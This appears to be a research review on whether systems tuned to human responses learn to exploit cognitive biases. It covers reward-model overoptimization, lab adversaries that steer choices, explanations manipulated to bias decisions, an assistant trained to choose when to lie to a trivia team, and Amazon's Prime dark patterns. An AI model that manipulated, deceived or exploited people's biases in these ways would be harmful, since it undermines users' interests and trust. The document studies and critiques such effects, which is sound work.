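# Evidence on whether optimized AI systems learn to exploit human cognitive biases

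## What counts as learning to exploit a bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to judge or choose differently from what the facts or one's own goals would support. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read that Linda is 31, bright and outspoken, studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Random mistakes would roughly cancel out across many people, but these mistakes all go in the same direction, so a system rewarded for the popular answer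 will tend toward the wrong one.

Engineers adjust many AI systems, by machine learning or repeated testing, to raise a measured score that depends on how people respond, such as clicks, purchases, ratings or time spent. The score is a proxy for what the engineers or the users really want. A system exploits a bias when it raises the proxy by way of that bias, whether or not anyone intended it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a hypothetical example in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A video service that maximizes engagement might learn to steer people into long series, because viewers who have already spent hours on a series tend to keep watching even when they have stopped enjoying it, which psychologists call the sunk cost fallacy.

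### How a system is tuned to human responses

The simplest method is the A/B test. A company shows version A of a page to one random group of users and version B to another, then compares the groups on a metric. *A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023), a review of 141 studies, describes three phases. The designers first set a hypothesis, a duration and a metric such as the click-through rate. They then run both versions on the live site, and finally use a statistical test to judge whether the difference is real. If version B does better, the company can give it to everyone, though the click-through rate doesn't show why more people clicked.

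An A/B test splits traffic evenly until it ends, so half the users see the losing version. A multi-armed bandit algorithm moves traffic toward the better version while the test is still running. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) explains that the algorithm has to balance exploring (trying versions it knows little about) against exploiting, which in this literature only means using the best option found so far. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes one designed for Yahoo's front page, where editors write several headlines for an article. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible click rates for each headline. For each visitor, it draws a random value from every range and shows the headline with the highest value. It updates the ranges with the new clicks every five minutes. In simulations built on Yahoo's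 traffic, this method got 3.69% more clicks than splitting traffic evenly for an hour and then showing everyone the winner.

Bandits can also use data about each visitor, such as location or device, to learn which version works best for which visitors. Recommender systems do something similar when they predict how each user will respond to films, products or posts and choose what to show them. Engagement-based ranking of social media feeds is the most familiar example.

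In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it toward those that earn more reward. A basic bandit treats each choice separately, but RL can credit an action with reward that arrives much later. This matters because some biases take time to exploit. Carroll and colleagues point out that no recommender can get a user addicted in a single step, but a capable one that optimizes over many steps could shift the user gradually.

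People cannot score every answer a chat model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with paid annotators ranking possible answers. Developers combine the rankings, train the reward model on the result, and then use RL to make the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now one component of this stage, alongside newer training on tasks with verifiable answers, which depends less on annotators' impressions.

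The standard way of fitting a reward model has a gap that bears directly on biases. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta\,(r_1 - r_2)\big)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden values of the two answers and $\beta$ says how consistently people choose the better one. With a fixed $\beta$, as Horter and colleagues observe, the formula treats every departure from the hidden values as uniform noise. Suppose annotators reliably overrate some kind of answer, say one that agrees with their own opinions (the seed of sycophancy in chat models). The formula has nowhere to put that lean except in $r$ itself, and the reward model learns it as value.

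There is some evidence that errors in real annotation data don't cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and directional. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency is not the same as cognitive bias, so this doesn't show that cognitive biases caused the errors.

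### Why nobody has to intend it

A little algebra shows how exploitation can arise with no one aiming at it. Let the measured response to a candidate (a headline, an answer, a page layout) be

$$m = q + b$$

where $q$ is the real value to the person and $b$ is the part of the response that comes from bias. Suppose that across candidates $q$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The optimizer sees only $m$ and keeps the candidate with the highest.

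The variance of $m$ is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's $m$ at about 2.80. That gain divides between the two parts in proportion to their variances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this for a reward model with independent noise. Real value supplies 80% of the variance and gains about 2.24, while bias supplies the other 20% and gains about 0.56, even though nobody looked for a bias or needed to know that one existed. With 10,000 candidates, the gains grow to about 3.44 and 0.86.

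In this case people still come out ahead, because $q$ rises too. When $q$ and $b$ are negatively correlated, so that the candidates with the most pull tend to be worth less, the outcome depends on which of the two varies more. With a correlation of −0.8 and the same standard deviations as before, the winner gains 2.24 in $q$ and *loses* 0.56 in $b$, so selection favors less biased candidates. If the standard deviations are swapped, so that bias varies twice as much as value, the winner gains 2.24 in $b$ and loses 0.56 in $q$, while the measured score still goes up by 1.68. In general, picking the top $m$ lowers $q$ only if the correlation is below −sd($q$)/sd($b$), which is impossible unless bias varies more than value. That may well be true of headlines for a single article, since they all lead to the same text and differ mostly in their pull.

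Assuming normal distributions is also optimistic. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) The paper finds that if the gap between measure and goal has a heavy enough tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but not very rare, a higher score goes with a lower real value among the top scorers, even without any built-in correlation.

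Gao and colleagues saw a decline of this sort in practice. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then optimized answers against the smaller models, either by RL or by keeping the best of *n* answers, as in the worked example. The scores the large model gave these answers first rose and then fell. They note that independent normal noise cannot produce that fall. But because the judge was a model, the experiment concerns imperfect proxies in general and involves no human bias.

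Some definitions of manipulation require intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines it as deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases. The European Union's AI Act is broader. Recital 29 covers AI systems that have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behavior, where significant harm is likely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines apply the Act's ban even when the provider meant no harm, unless the result was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

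### Giving people what they like

A system can raise its score without exploiting a bias. For example, a music service that learns that a listener loves jazz, and plays more of it, raises $m$ through $q$. Exploiting a bias can raise clicks and minutes in the same way, so a rising score alone is not evidence of exploitation.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would have welcomed the refill. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next item; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether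 to leave. Longer sessions can therefore mean that the user is happier or that the impulsive self is making more of the decisions. This ambiguity arises even though the platform's only goal in the model is the user's welfare. Whether appealing to impulse does harm depends, in their account, on the content.

Users can push back, but doing so takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who wants calm music for work but uses a service that profits from long autoplay sessions. If other music holds this listener four times as long as calm music does, the algorithm gets more listening time by offering calm music only when the listener starts the other music less than a quarter as often as calm music.

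### Inheriting a bias and exploiting one

AI systems also pick up human biases from their training data, which is different from learning to exploit them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people arrays of twelve faces for half a second each and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on those answers gave that response 65% of the time. New participants, who saw the network's answer after giving their own, went from answering "more sad" 50% of the time to 56% on average, and reached 61% in the last block of trials.

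The network amplified a small human bias and passed it back to people, but it did not exploit anything. Its training rewarded matching old labels, and the amplification came from noise in those labels. When the researchers trained it on random labels with a 3% tilt toward sadness, it called every array sad. The network would have been the same if the later participants had ignored its answers. Exploitation requires people's biased reactions to affect the score used to optimize the system.

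In chat models, copying a human bias is easy to confuse with learning to exploit one. A model that makes the Linda mistake may have copied it from text on the internet, or RLHF may have strengthened it because annotators fell for it. The output is the same in both cases, but comparing the model before and after RLHF can help tell them apart.

### Four tests for a documented case

A documented case of a system learning to exploit a bias should pass four tests.

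1. There is a named bias, one that psychologists have established independently of the case. "People clicked more" does not name one.
2. There is a tactic that works through that bias: something the system does whose effect would shrink if people did not have the bias.
3. There is evidence that optimization increased the tactic. An incentive is not enough. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may fail to act on one because of limited data or insufficient training. Better evidence compares the system before and after tuning, or tuned for different scores.
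4. There is a cost to the person by that person's own standards, such as regret, a purchase the person would have refused if well informed, or a false belief on a matter where the person wanted the truth. An observer's low opinion of how someone spends an evening does not count.

Each test needs separate evidence. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behavior. A tactic can also work through a bias without harming the person. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donor forms, where the default strongly affects registration because people tend to keep it.

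### Designed, selected, emergent

Cases that pass can still differ in where the tactic came from. A tactic is *designed* if a person devised it to work on a bias, like a false countdown timer written to rush buyers. It is *selected* if people wrote it as one of several variants and it was then chosen based on a metric, like headlines written by Yahoo's editors and chosen based on clicks. It is *emergent* if the learning system produced it without anyone specifying it, as the recommender in the sunk cost example would. A timer built to rush buyers still counts as designed if it later won an A/B test, because the test explains only why it was kept.

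Whether developers knew about a tactic is a separate question from how it arose. An editor may withhold the key fact from a headline out of habit, with no theory of curiosity, and nobody at the company may ever learn why that headline performed best. A team may also find an emergent tactic in its logs, understand it, and leave it running because the metrics are good. That decision affects the team's responsibility, but the tactic is still emergent. An internal memo can therefore prove that a company knew about a tactic without establishing how the tactic arose.

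## Laboratory systems trained to steer human choices

The origin of a tactic is easiest to establish in a laboratory, where researchers can give a system a steering goal, leave the method to a learning algorithm and try the result on people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this with three simple tasks. RL needs far more practice rounds than volunteers can supply, so they trained their system on an imitation of people. The work had three stages:

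1. They took records of people doing a task in the ordinary way and trained a recurrent neural network to predict each next choice. A network of this kind keeps a running memory, which it updates after every choice and reward. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices people really made. The researchers put no theory of human psychology into it.
2. They froze this network and trained an RL system, which they call the adversary, to play against it. The adversary controlled what the simulated person saw or earned, and it scored when the simulated person did what the researchers wanted.
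3. They put the adversary in front of new people. In two of the three tasks, the imitation network now followed the real person's choices, and the adversary used the network's updated memory to decide its next move.

The network that imitates people is the weak point of this method, because a successful adversary may push people into situations that rarely occur in ordinary play, where the network has had few examples to learn from. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks very small, with at most ten units, to limit this problem.

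### Hiding rewards where nobody looks

In the first task, a person picks the left or the right square 100 times. After each pick, the person sees a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each pick, the adversary decides which squares will pay. Its goal is to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it can't assign more rewards to the target.

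People see only the outcome of the square they pick, which creates a loophole. A reward on the other square still counts toward that square's 25, but the person never learns it was there.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a person is 90% likely to pick the target on 50 of 100 trials and equally likely to pick either square on the other 50. On average, the person picks the target 70 times and the other square 30 times. If the adversary places all 50 rewards, 25 per square, on the trials where the person leans toward the target, the person collects an average of 22.5 rewards from the target and 2.5 from the other square. The target then seems to give a reward about 32% of the time and the other square about 8%, although each has a reward on 25% of trials.

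Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation network on earlier data from 484 people, then recruited 157 new people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The new participants picked the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. The adversary had reached 76.4% in simulation, so real people were somewhat harder to steer than the imitation network.

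The researchers worked out the adversary's tactics by watching it play against the network. In one run, it first rewarded every choice of the target. Once the simulated person had settled there, the adversary rewarded the target only occasionally, which psychologists call partial reinforcement. This kept the person choosing the target and saved rewards for later. Meanwhile, the adversary used up the other square's rewards by assigning them when the person was unlikely to choose that square. If the person switched squares, it briefly increased the rewards on the target.

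In another run, the simulated person tended to alternate between the squares, returning to the target right after trying the other square and getting no reward. The adversary put a reward on the other square for that next trial, when the person was likely to choose the target. These tactics emerged without anyone specifying them.

Being steerable is not in itself a sign of human bias. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q$ of what each option pays. After each choice it moves the chosen option's estimate toward the reward $r$ that it has just received:

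$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. The algorithm has no human psychology at all, and it still picked the target 73.4% of the time. Any learner that judges its options by what it happens to see is vulnerable to someone who controls what it sees.

Different tactics worked on Q-learners and on the model imitating people. In simulation, the adversary trained on human data got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the adversary trained on Q-learners got the model imitating people to choose it 58.1% of the time. The successful method against Q-learners was to place a few rewards on the target through the first half of the session and none on the other square, which kept the Q-learner's estimate of the other square low. The adversary trained on human data had learned to time its rewards around habits such as returning to the target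 after a miss. A Q-learner adjusts its estimates gradually and has no such habit, so the hidden rewards probably arrive at the wrong moments.

This cross-test is good evidence that the adversary had found something particular to people, or at least to the model imitating them, but it does not identify what. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the exploited tendencies as "distilled, implicit generalizations" of traditional cognitive biases and leave how the two are related to future research. The experiment therefore provides clear evidence of optimization and an emergent tactic, but does not tie that tactic to a named bias.

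### Slips of attention and a game of trust

The second task measures self-control. In each of 350 trials, people see a shape and should press the space bar if it is the common one and hold back if it is the rare one, which appears in a tenth of the trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It received no information about how the person was doing, so it could not adapt to individual people.

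People made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's ordering and 9.5 with a random one. The adversary moved the rare shapes toward the end, when people in the training data had made mistakes more often. It didn't group them all there, probably because people would then have stayed alert for one short stretch. The difference is statistically reliable, with 139 people facing the adversary, but lapses of attention are a weak example of cognitive bias.

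The third task is a ten-round game between an investor, played by a person, and a trustee, played by the adversary. The investor gets 20 units each round and can send some or all of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee chooses how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play with a trustee that repaid random amounts. They tended to invest more after a generous repayment, which gives a selfish trustee a reason to be generous for a while.

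Researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It repaid well in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When a person invested very little early on, the adversary sent back up to 75% to encourage a larger investment. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

A second adversary was trained by the same method but rewarded for a smaller gap between the two players' total earnings. In tests on 155 people, it did narrow the gap. When a person invested 10 units, for example, the adversary received 30 and returned about a third, which left both players with about 20.

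The profit-seeking trustee is the closest of these systems to a commercial one. In the first two tasks, the researchers rewarded the steering itself by counting target picks or errors. In this task they rewarded income, and the system learned to build trust and then profit from it. It is doubtful that this strategy exploits a bias, because investing more with a partner who has repaid well is sensible. In all three tasks, the experimenters chose a goal that steering would serve. The results therefore show that a system can learn such tactics, but not how often one tuned for clicks or sales would learn them.

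### A hand-written rule that did as well

The task with the two squares came from the Choice Engineering Competition, which Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The competition was meant to test whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than psychological rules of thumb do. It asked researchers to submit ways of assigning the rewards under the same limit of 25 per option. Entrants could submit a static schedule, fixed in advance, or a dynamic program that reacts to each person's choices.

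A computer can use a model of choice to search the roughly $6 \times 10^{46}$ possible static schedules for the one to which the model responds most strongly, but the model has to be accurate. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, Q-learners chose the target 64% of the time under a static schedule tuned to Q-learning, 55% under a rule of thumb that puts the target's rewards first and the other option's last, and 53% under a schedule tuned to a different model of choice.

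The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk. The overall winner was a handwritten dynamic program, which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the winning team's account, the idea came from watching colleagues try static schedules and repeatedly remark that they had figured out the logic. The team guessed that a feeling of understanding the pattern might attract people even when it earned them nothing.

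Their program, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), first rewards every second pick of the target. It then rewards every third, fourth and fifth pick in turn, before rewarding picks more often again toward the end. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only when the person commits to the target again. The program places the other option's rewards on trials where the person expects a reward from the target, and leaves any that remain for the final trials.

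The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than under any other entry, static or dynamic. Dezfouli and colleagues got nearly the same result, 70%, with a trained adversary. Both methods give many rewards early, then space them out, and hide the other option's rewards while the person is committed to the target. The adversary learned these tactics and RaCaS was designed to use them, but it would be hard to tell the two methods apart from a log of the rewards.

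On this task, then, machine learning only matched human ingenuity. The comparison is loose because the trained adversary was not entered in the competition and was tested on a separate, smaller sample, although both groups of participants came from Mechanical Turk and received the same pay. The adversary was also a small network from 2020, so the tie is weak evidence of what a current system could learn from the same data.

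In May 2025, Dan, Loewenstein and their colleague Ori Plonsky published the organizers' results. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a news release about their paper, reports that the most effective schedule came from a model called CATIE, and that this schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone. Plonsky and Ido Erev built CATIE from several tendencies that people show when they learn from experience, such as sticking with their last choice and following recent trends. The ranking must cover only static schedules, since RaCaS, a dynamic entry, beat all of them.

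The RaCaS team also submitted static schedules built on rules of thumb, and the better one reached about 64%, not significantly different from the static winner. The organizers' finding may still hold for the intuitive schedules taken together. CATIE is also a psychological theory that people wrote, and the computer searched for the schedule that suited it best.

The case that RaCaS exploits an identifiable tendency is stronger than the case for the trained adversary, because its makers started from such a tendency. But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a liking for predictability from a wish for control or an aversion to risk. The program's success may also be partly due to misinformation, since the people it steered saw fewer rewards per pick on the other option.

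RaCaS cost participants only about three to five cents each, and they also received a fixed payment of 40 cents. They collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would expect from flipping a coin before each pick. Under the other algorithms, people who divided their picks fairly evenly collected 30.6, and the rest collected 28.6. Dezfouli and colleagues also paid people in cents. Someone who has noticed a pleasing pattern may not bother to check the alternative for one cent but might check it carefully for a hundred dollars. None of these experiments tested whether larger payments would change people's choices in this way.

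### Altered images

Steering can also work on perception. Researchers have known for years that small changes to a photograph's pixels can make an image-recognition network misclassify it. To find such a change, a program calculates how each pixel affects the network's confidence that the picture shows, say, a cat. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise this confidence, and repeats. A cap on the size of the change keeps the photograph looking almost the same.

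Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether these changes affect people too. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. The researchers had altered one copy to look more like a cat to a network and the other to look more like a truck. They asked people which copy was more cat-like in some blocks of trials and which was more truck-like in others. People could look for as long as they wanted.

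When no pixel was changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the copy favored by the alteration 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that had not been used to make the images. The effect on people grew with larger changes and averaged five to seven percentage points above chance across all the sizes tested. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. In a separate test, people rarely misidentified altered pictures, even with the largest changes used in these experiments. They still recognized an omelette as an omelette, but the alteration influenced their choice when they had little else to base it on.

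The researchers optimized the images against neural networks, so no system learned from people. The effect carried over to human viewers because human and machine vision are sensitive to some of the same fine patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that even a weak effect could matter if applied to very large audiences. They also caution that making a politician's photograph slightly more cat-like is very different from making the politician seem trustworthy, which they did not test.

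In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated ambiguous handwritten digits, such as one between a 3 and a 7, and asked people which digit they saw. After excluding participants who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people. Tuning image-recognition networks on everyone's answers improved predictions of people's answers on these images by about 20 percentage points. Tuning a separate copy for each person added about 5 points more, and predictions improved for 241 of the 246.

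They then used the networks of two people to generate images that one person should read as one digit and the other as another. When shown to the same two people, the images split their answers significantly more often than a random baseline did. An ambiguous digit has no right answer, so neither person was making an error. The experiment targeted known individuals, using a few hundred answers from each, whereas what psychologists call biases are average tendencies across groups.

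### Explanations fitted to the reader

Doctors, loan officers and judges increasingly see an AI system's recommendation together with an explanation of it. A common kind of explanation gives each feature of the case a score for how strongly it counted for or against the recommendation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) asked whether a system could learn to change people's decisions by adjusting those scores without changing the recommendation.

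They used four tasks. People judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. For each task, Li and Yin first recorded the decisions of between 42 and 80 people. They trained a small neural network to predict these decisions from the case $x$, the recommendation $y_m$ and the list of scores $e$. It was right 65% to 79% of the time. They then searched for a new list $e'$ that would make a chosen decision $\hat y$ as likely as possible:

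$$\max_{e'} \; P(\hat y \mid x, y_m, e') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big) = y_m$$

The condition requires the scores to add up in favor of the recommendation (coded as +1 or −1), so that the explanation doesn't openly contradict it. The scores don't have to reflect how the AI system reached its answer. The search began from random numbers and had no access to that system.

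Li and Yin first chose discriminatory targets, such as getting people in the income task to judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women earned less. New participants saw either the manipulated explanations or ones from two standard methods, always with the same recommendations. The researchers then compared false positive and false negative rates between groups, such as men and women. The manipulated explanations made decisions significantly less fair on false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and on false negatives in the biased-text task. The result for toxic texts was only marginal. Three of the eight comparisons therefore showed a clear effect, which is less sweeping than Li and Yin's conclusion that these explanations easily influence people.

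Using the same method to steer people toward the decisions most likely to be correct significantly raised their accuracy in every task except toxicity, where it was already above 80%. Participants did not seem to notice either kind of manipulation. They rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones.

This is closer to a commercial product than the task of choosing between squares, because real decision aids display the element that was tuned. However, the experiment does not isolate the bias at work. People may have given too much weight to whichever features had high scores, or the scores may have given them an excuse to follow a stereotype they already held. The network predicts the decision without distinguishing between these explanations.

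### An assistant that chooses when to mislead

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) trained a system to manage people's trust over time. Twenty-five teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered separately, saw the assistant's answer, and then divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they believed. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The assistant only supplied answers, whereas a chat model could also argue for them.

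For ten rounds the assistant answered honestly, with 75% accuracy. After that it tried to lower the team's score. A lie does the most damage when the team trusts the assistant, but it also reduces that trust, so the assistant needed to predict how people would react. One version used a small neural network trained on how students in the experiment had divided their points. It looked five rounds ahead to choose between a right and a wrong answer. Another used a formula for trust adapted from earlier psychological research.

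The version with the trained network significantly lowered the scores of its 13 teams. The 12 teams facing the formula had a smaller drop that was not statistically significant, and the difference between the two versions was significant. Here, unlike in the competition, a model learned from data beat one that people had written. But the formula was worse at predicting how students divided their points than the assumption that they trusted everyone equally.

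The system learned when to lie, but the researchers wrote the rule for how to lie, which was to agree with the team's most accurate member when that member was wrong. They did not test an assistant that lied at random moments, so part of the damage may have come simply from the team hearing more wrong answers.

Musaffar and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to machines, as the sort of weakness an attacker could use. But the students in their experiment became suspicious of the assistant as its mistakes added up, and gave its answers fewer and fewer points. They failed, however, to shift their trust toward their best teammate. The researchers expect the attack to be largely ineffective in the real world, because it depends on finding out right away who was correct.

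## Web pages, headlines and ads chosen by testing

On the commercial web, the optimizer is often a team of people running A/B tests. These tests can produce dark patterns, interface features that lead users to choices they would not make if well informed and unpressured.

### How a test can find a dark pattern

Imagine a streaming service whose designers are tidying up the account page. They try three places for the cancel option: a button at the top, a link at the bottom, and an entry inside a menu called "Plan details". The service shows each version to 20,000 subscribers and counts how many are still subscribed a month later. 800 people cancel with the button, 740 with the link, and 560 with the menu. Since the menu version clearly keeps the most subscribers, the service gives it to everyone.

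The count includes people who stayed for very different reasons. Some may have changed their minds about cancelling and been glad they did. Others looked for the cancel option, failed to find it and kept paying. The bias involved is the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever happens if one does nothing. In a subscription, that is another monthly charge. Bias doesn't fully explain why people stay, since a busy person may sensibly put off a tedious task. But someone who pays for months for a service they don't want is worse off by their own standards.

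In Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, designer Harry Brignull observes that once a test shows one design to be more profitable, a business will very likely adopt it with little further discussion, whether or not users understand the consequences. Nobody in this example set out to trap users. To show how large the default effect can be, Brignull describes a study in which Chile's consumer protection agency showed different cookie notices to over 70,000 people. The share who rejected tracking was 86 percentage points higher when rejection was the default.

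Routine testing probably helped produce the dark patterns now common online. Shops used tricks such as false closing-down sales long before the web, and research on cognitive biases later gave companies a list of principles. But a designer who knows that people value scarce things still has to decide whether a fake countdown should start at five minutes or fifteen, so that buyers hurry without panicking. A test can settle that quickly, refining a tactic that somebody designed.

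Testing can also lead to a dark pattern that nobody planned, because companies usually judge tests by short-term metrics. If a search engine shrinks the word "Sponsored" beside its ads, more people may click on them, some because they mistake the ads for ordinary results. The extra clicks show up at once, but any loss of trust takes much longer to appear, and the company may never measure it. Google once made its ads harder to distinguish from search results, and withdrew the change only after a public backlash.

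The same procedure can also lead to a message that does good. In 2013, the UK government tested eight versions of a page inviting people who had just renewed their vehicle tax to become organ donors. The registration rate was 2.3% for the plain version and 3.2% for the best one, which asked people whether they would accept a transplant themselves. The government's Behavioural Insights Team attributed the gain to reciprocity, the feeling that one should return favors. The message was honest, but a dishonest one with the same registration rate would have done equally well in the test.

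Researchers have found dark patterns on more than 1,200 shopping sites, including 140 with deceptive countdown timers. Finding these patterns is much easier than telling from a finished page whether its author meant to mislead or the page happened to do better in a test. Internal documents can help, and a lawsuit against Amazon made many of them public.

### Amazon Prime

In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery, video and other services. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes a page that interrupted shoppers on their way to the checkout. In May 2018, pressing the page's prominent orange "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" button enrolled the shopper in Prime. To refuse, shoppers had to click a much less conspicuous link that said they did not want fast, free shipping.

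Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, but from 2016 until about April 2023, cancelling online took at least six, across four pages with fifteen options in total. Amazon called the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

The FTC alleges that the Prime department regularly tested new designs for its sign-up pages, and that Amazon measured Iliad's success by the number of cancellations it prevented. This metric has the same flaw as the streaming service's. A group of Amazon staff found that some customers left Iliad early because they wrongly believed they had finished cancelling. Some people who entered Iliad without cancelling used no Prime services in the next thirty days, though the number is blacked out in the public version of the complaint.

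Amazon also tested clearer pages. In 2018, a team showed a small group of customers a page with a button labeled "Start your 30-day FREE trial" and a link labeled "No Thanks", with the price and automatic renewal moved out of the fine print. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime department ended the project. In 2019, senior vice president Russell Grandinetti told the department to improve the pages, but only "while not hurting signups". Amazon introduced a clearer page in the United States in September 2020. Subscriptions fell again, and in December executives decided to bring back the old version.

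These tests are useful evidence because they removed the suspected tactic and measured what happened. Sign-ups fell, as one would expect if some people had been joining by mistake. The fall alone doesn't prove this, since a button offering free delivery may simply attract more people than one offering a trial. But Amazon also surveyed customers who cancelled, and some said they did so because they had never meant to sign up.

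According to the complaint, Amazon judged the Prime department largely by its number of subscribers, and a separate design group partly by how many customer "frustrations" it eliminated. Looking at the same results, the Prime department opposed the clearer pages and the design group favored them. A 2020 memo from the Prime department called its earlier approach "short sighted" because its experiments had focused on sign-ups and paid members and used the existing page as the baseline. If the baseline includes accidental sign-ups, a clearer page that prevents them will appear to perform worse.

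Iliad appears to have been a deliberate tactic, since the FTC alleges that its main purpose was to thwart people who wanted to cancel. The origin of the sign-up page is less clear, because the published passages contain much more about why Amazon kept it than about who first wrote the orange button, or why. Staff also repeatedly told executives why the confusing pages did better. The Amazon documents are therefore stronger evidence that testing keeps dark patterns in place than that it creates them without anyone noticing.

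The role of cognitive bias also varies. Failing to show a price clearly can mislead even someone with sound judgment. Automatic renewal depends more on the default effect. According to one internal memo, people who signed up unknowingly could go through several billing cycles without using any benefits.

Most of this account comes from one side of a lawsuit. Amazon argued that Prime's benefits attract its members and that its designs were in line with, or clearer than, those of other subscription services, according to OPB's *Did Amazon trick people into paying for Prime?* (2025). MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025) reports that, shortly before the trial, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken a federal law on online subscriptions by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled in September 2025, two days after opening arguments.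 Neither the company nor its executives admitted guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), and no jury decided whether the pages were deceptive.

Under the settlement, Amazon must pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that unwanted enrollment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million people. Amazon must also provide a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel by the same method they used to join.

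### How strongly dark patterns move people

Most of Amazon's figures are blacked out in the public complaint, so experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports two large experiments on representative samples of American consumers. The researchers offered participants a paid service that supposedly protected against identity theft. When the screen simply let them accept or decline, about 11% accepted. A mild set of dark patterns, which included labeling acceptance as "recommended" and adding steps to refusal, raised this to about 26%. An aggressive set, which added more screens and a confusingly worded question, raised it to about 42%.

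Only the aggressive version provoked a strong backlash. A company that tests designs and also tracks complaints or departures would therefore have a reason to drop the aggressive version, but it might see nothing wrong with the mild one. People with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than people with more education.

In the second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual tactics. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other people were doing worked moderately well. Messages urging people to act now did not increase acceptance.

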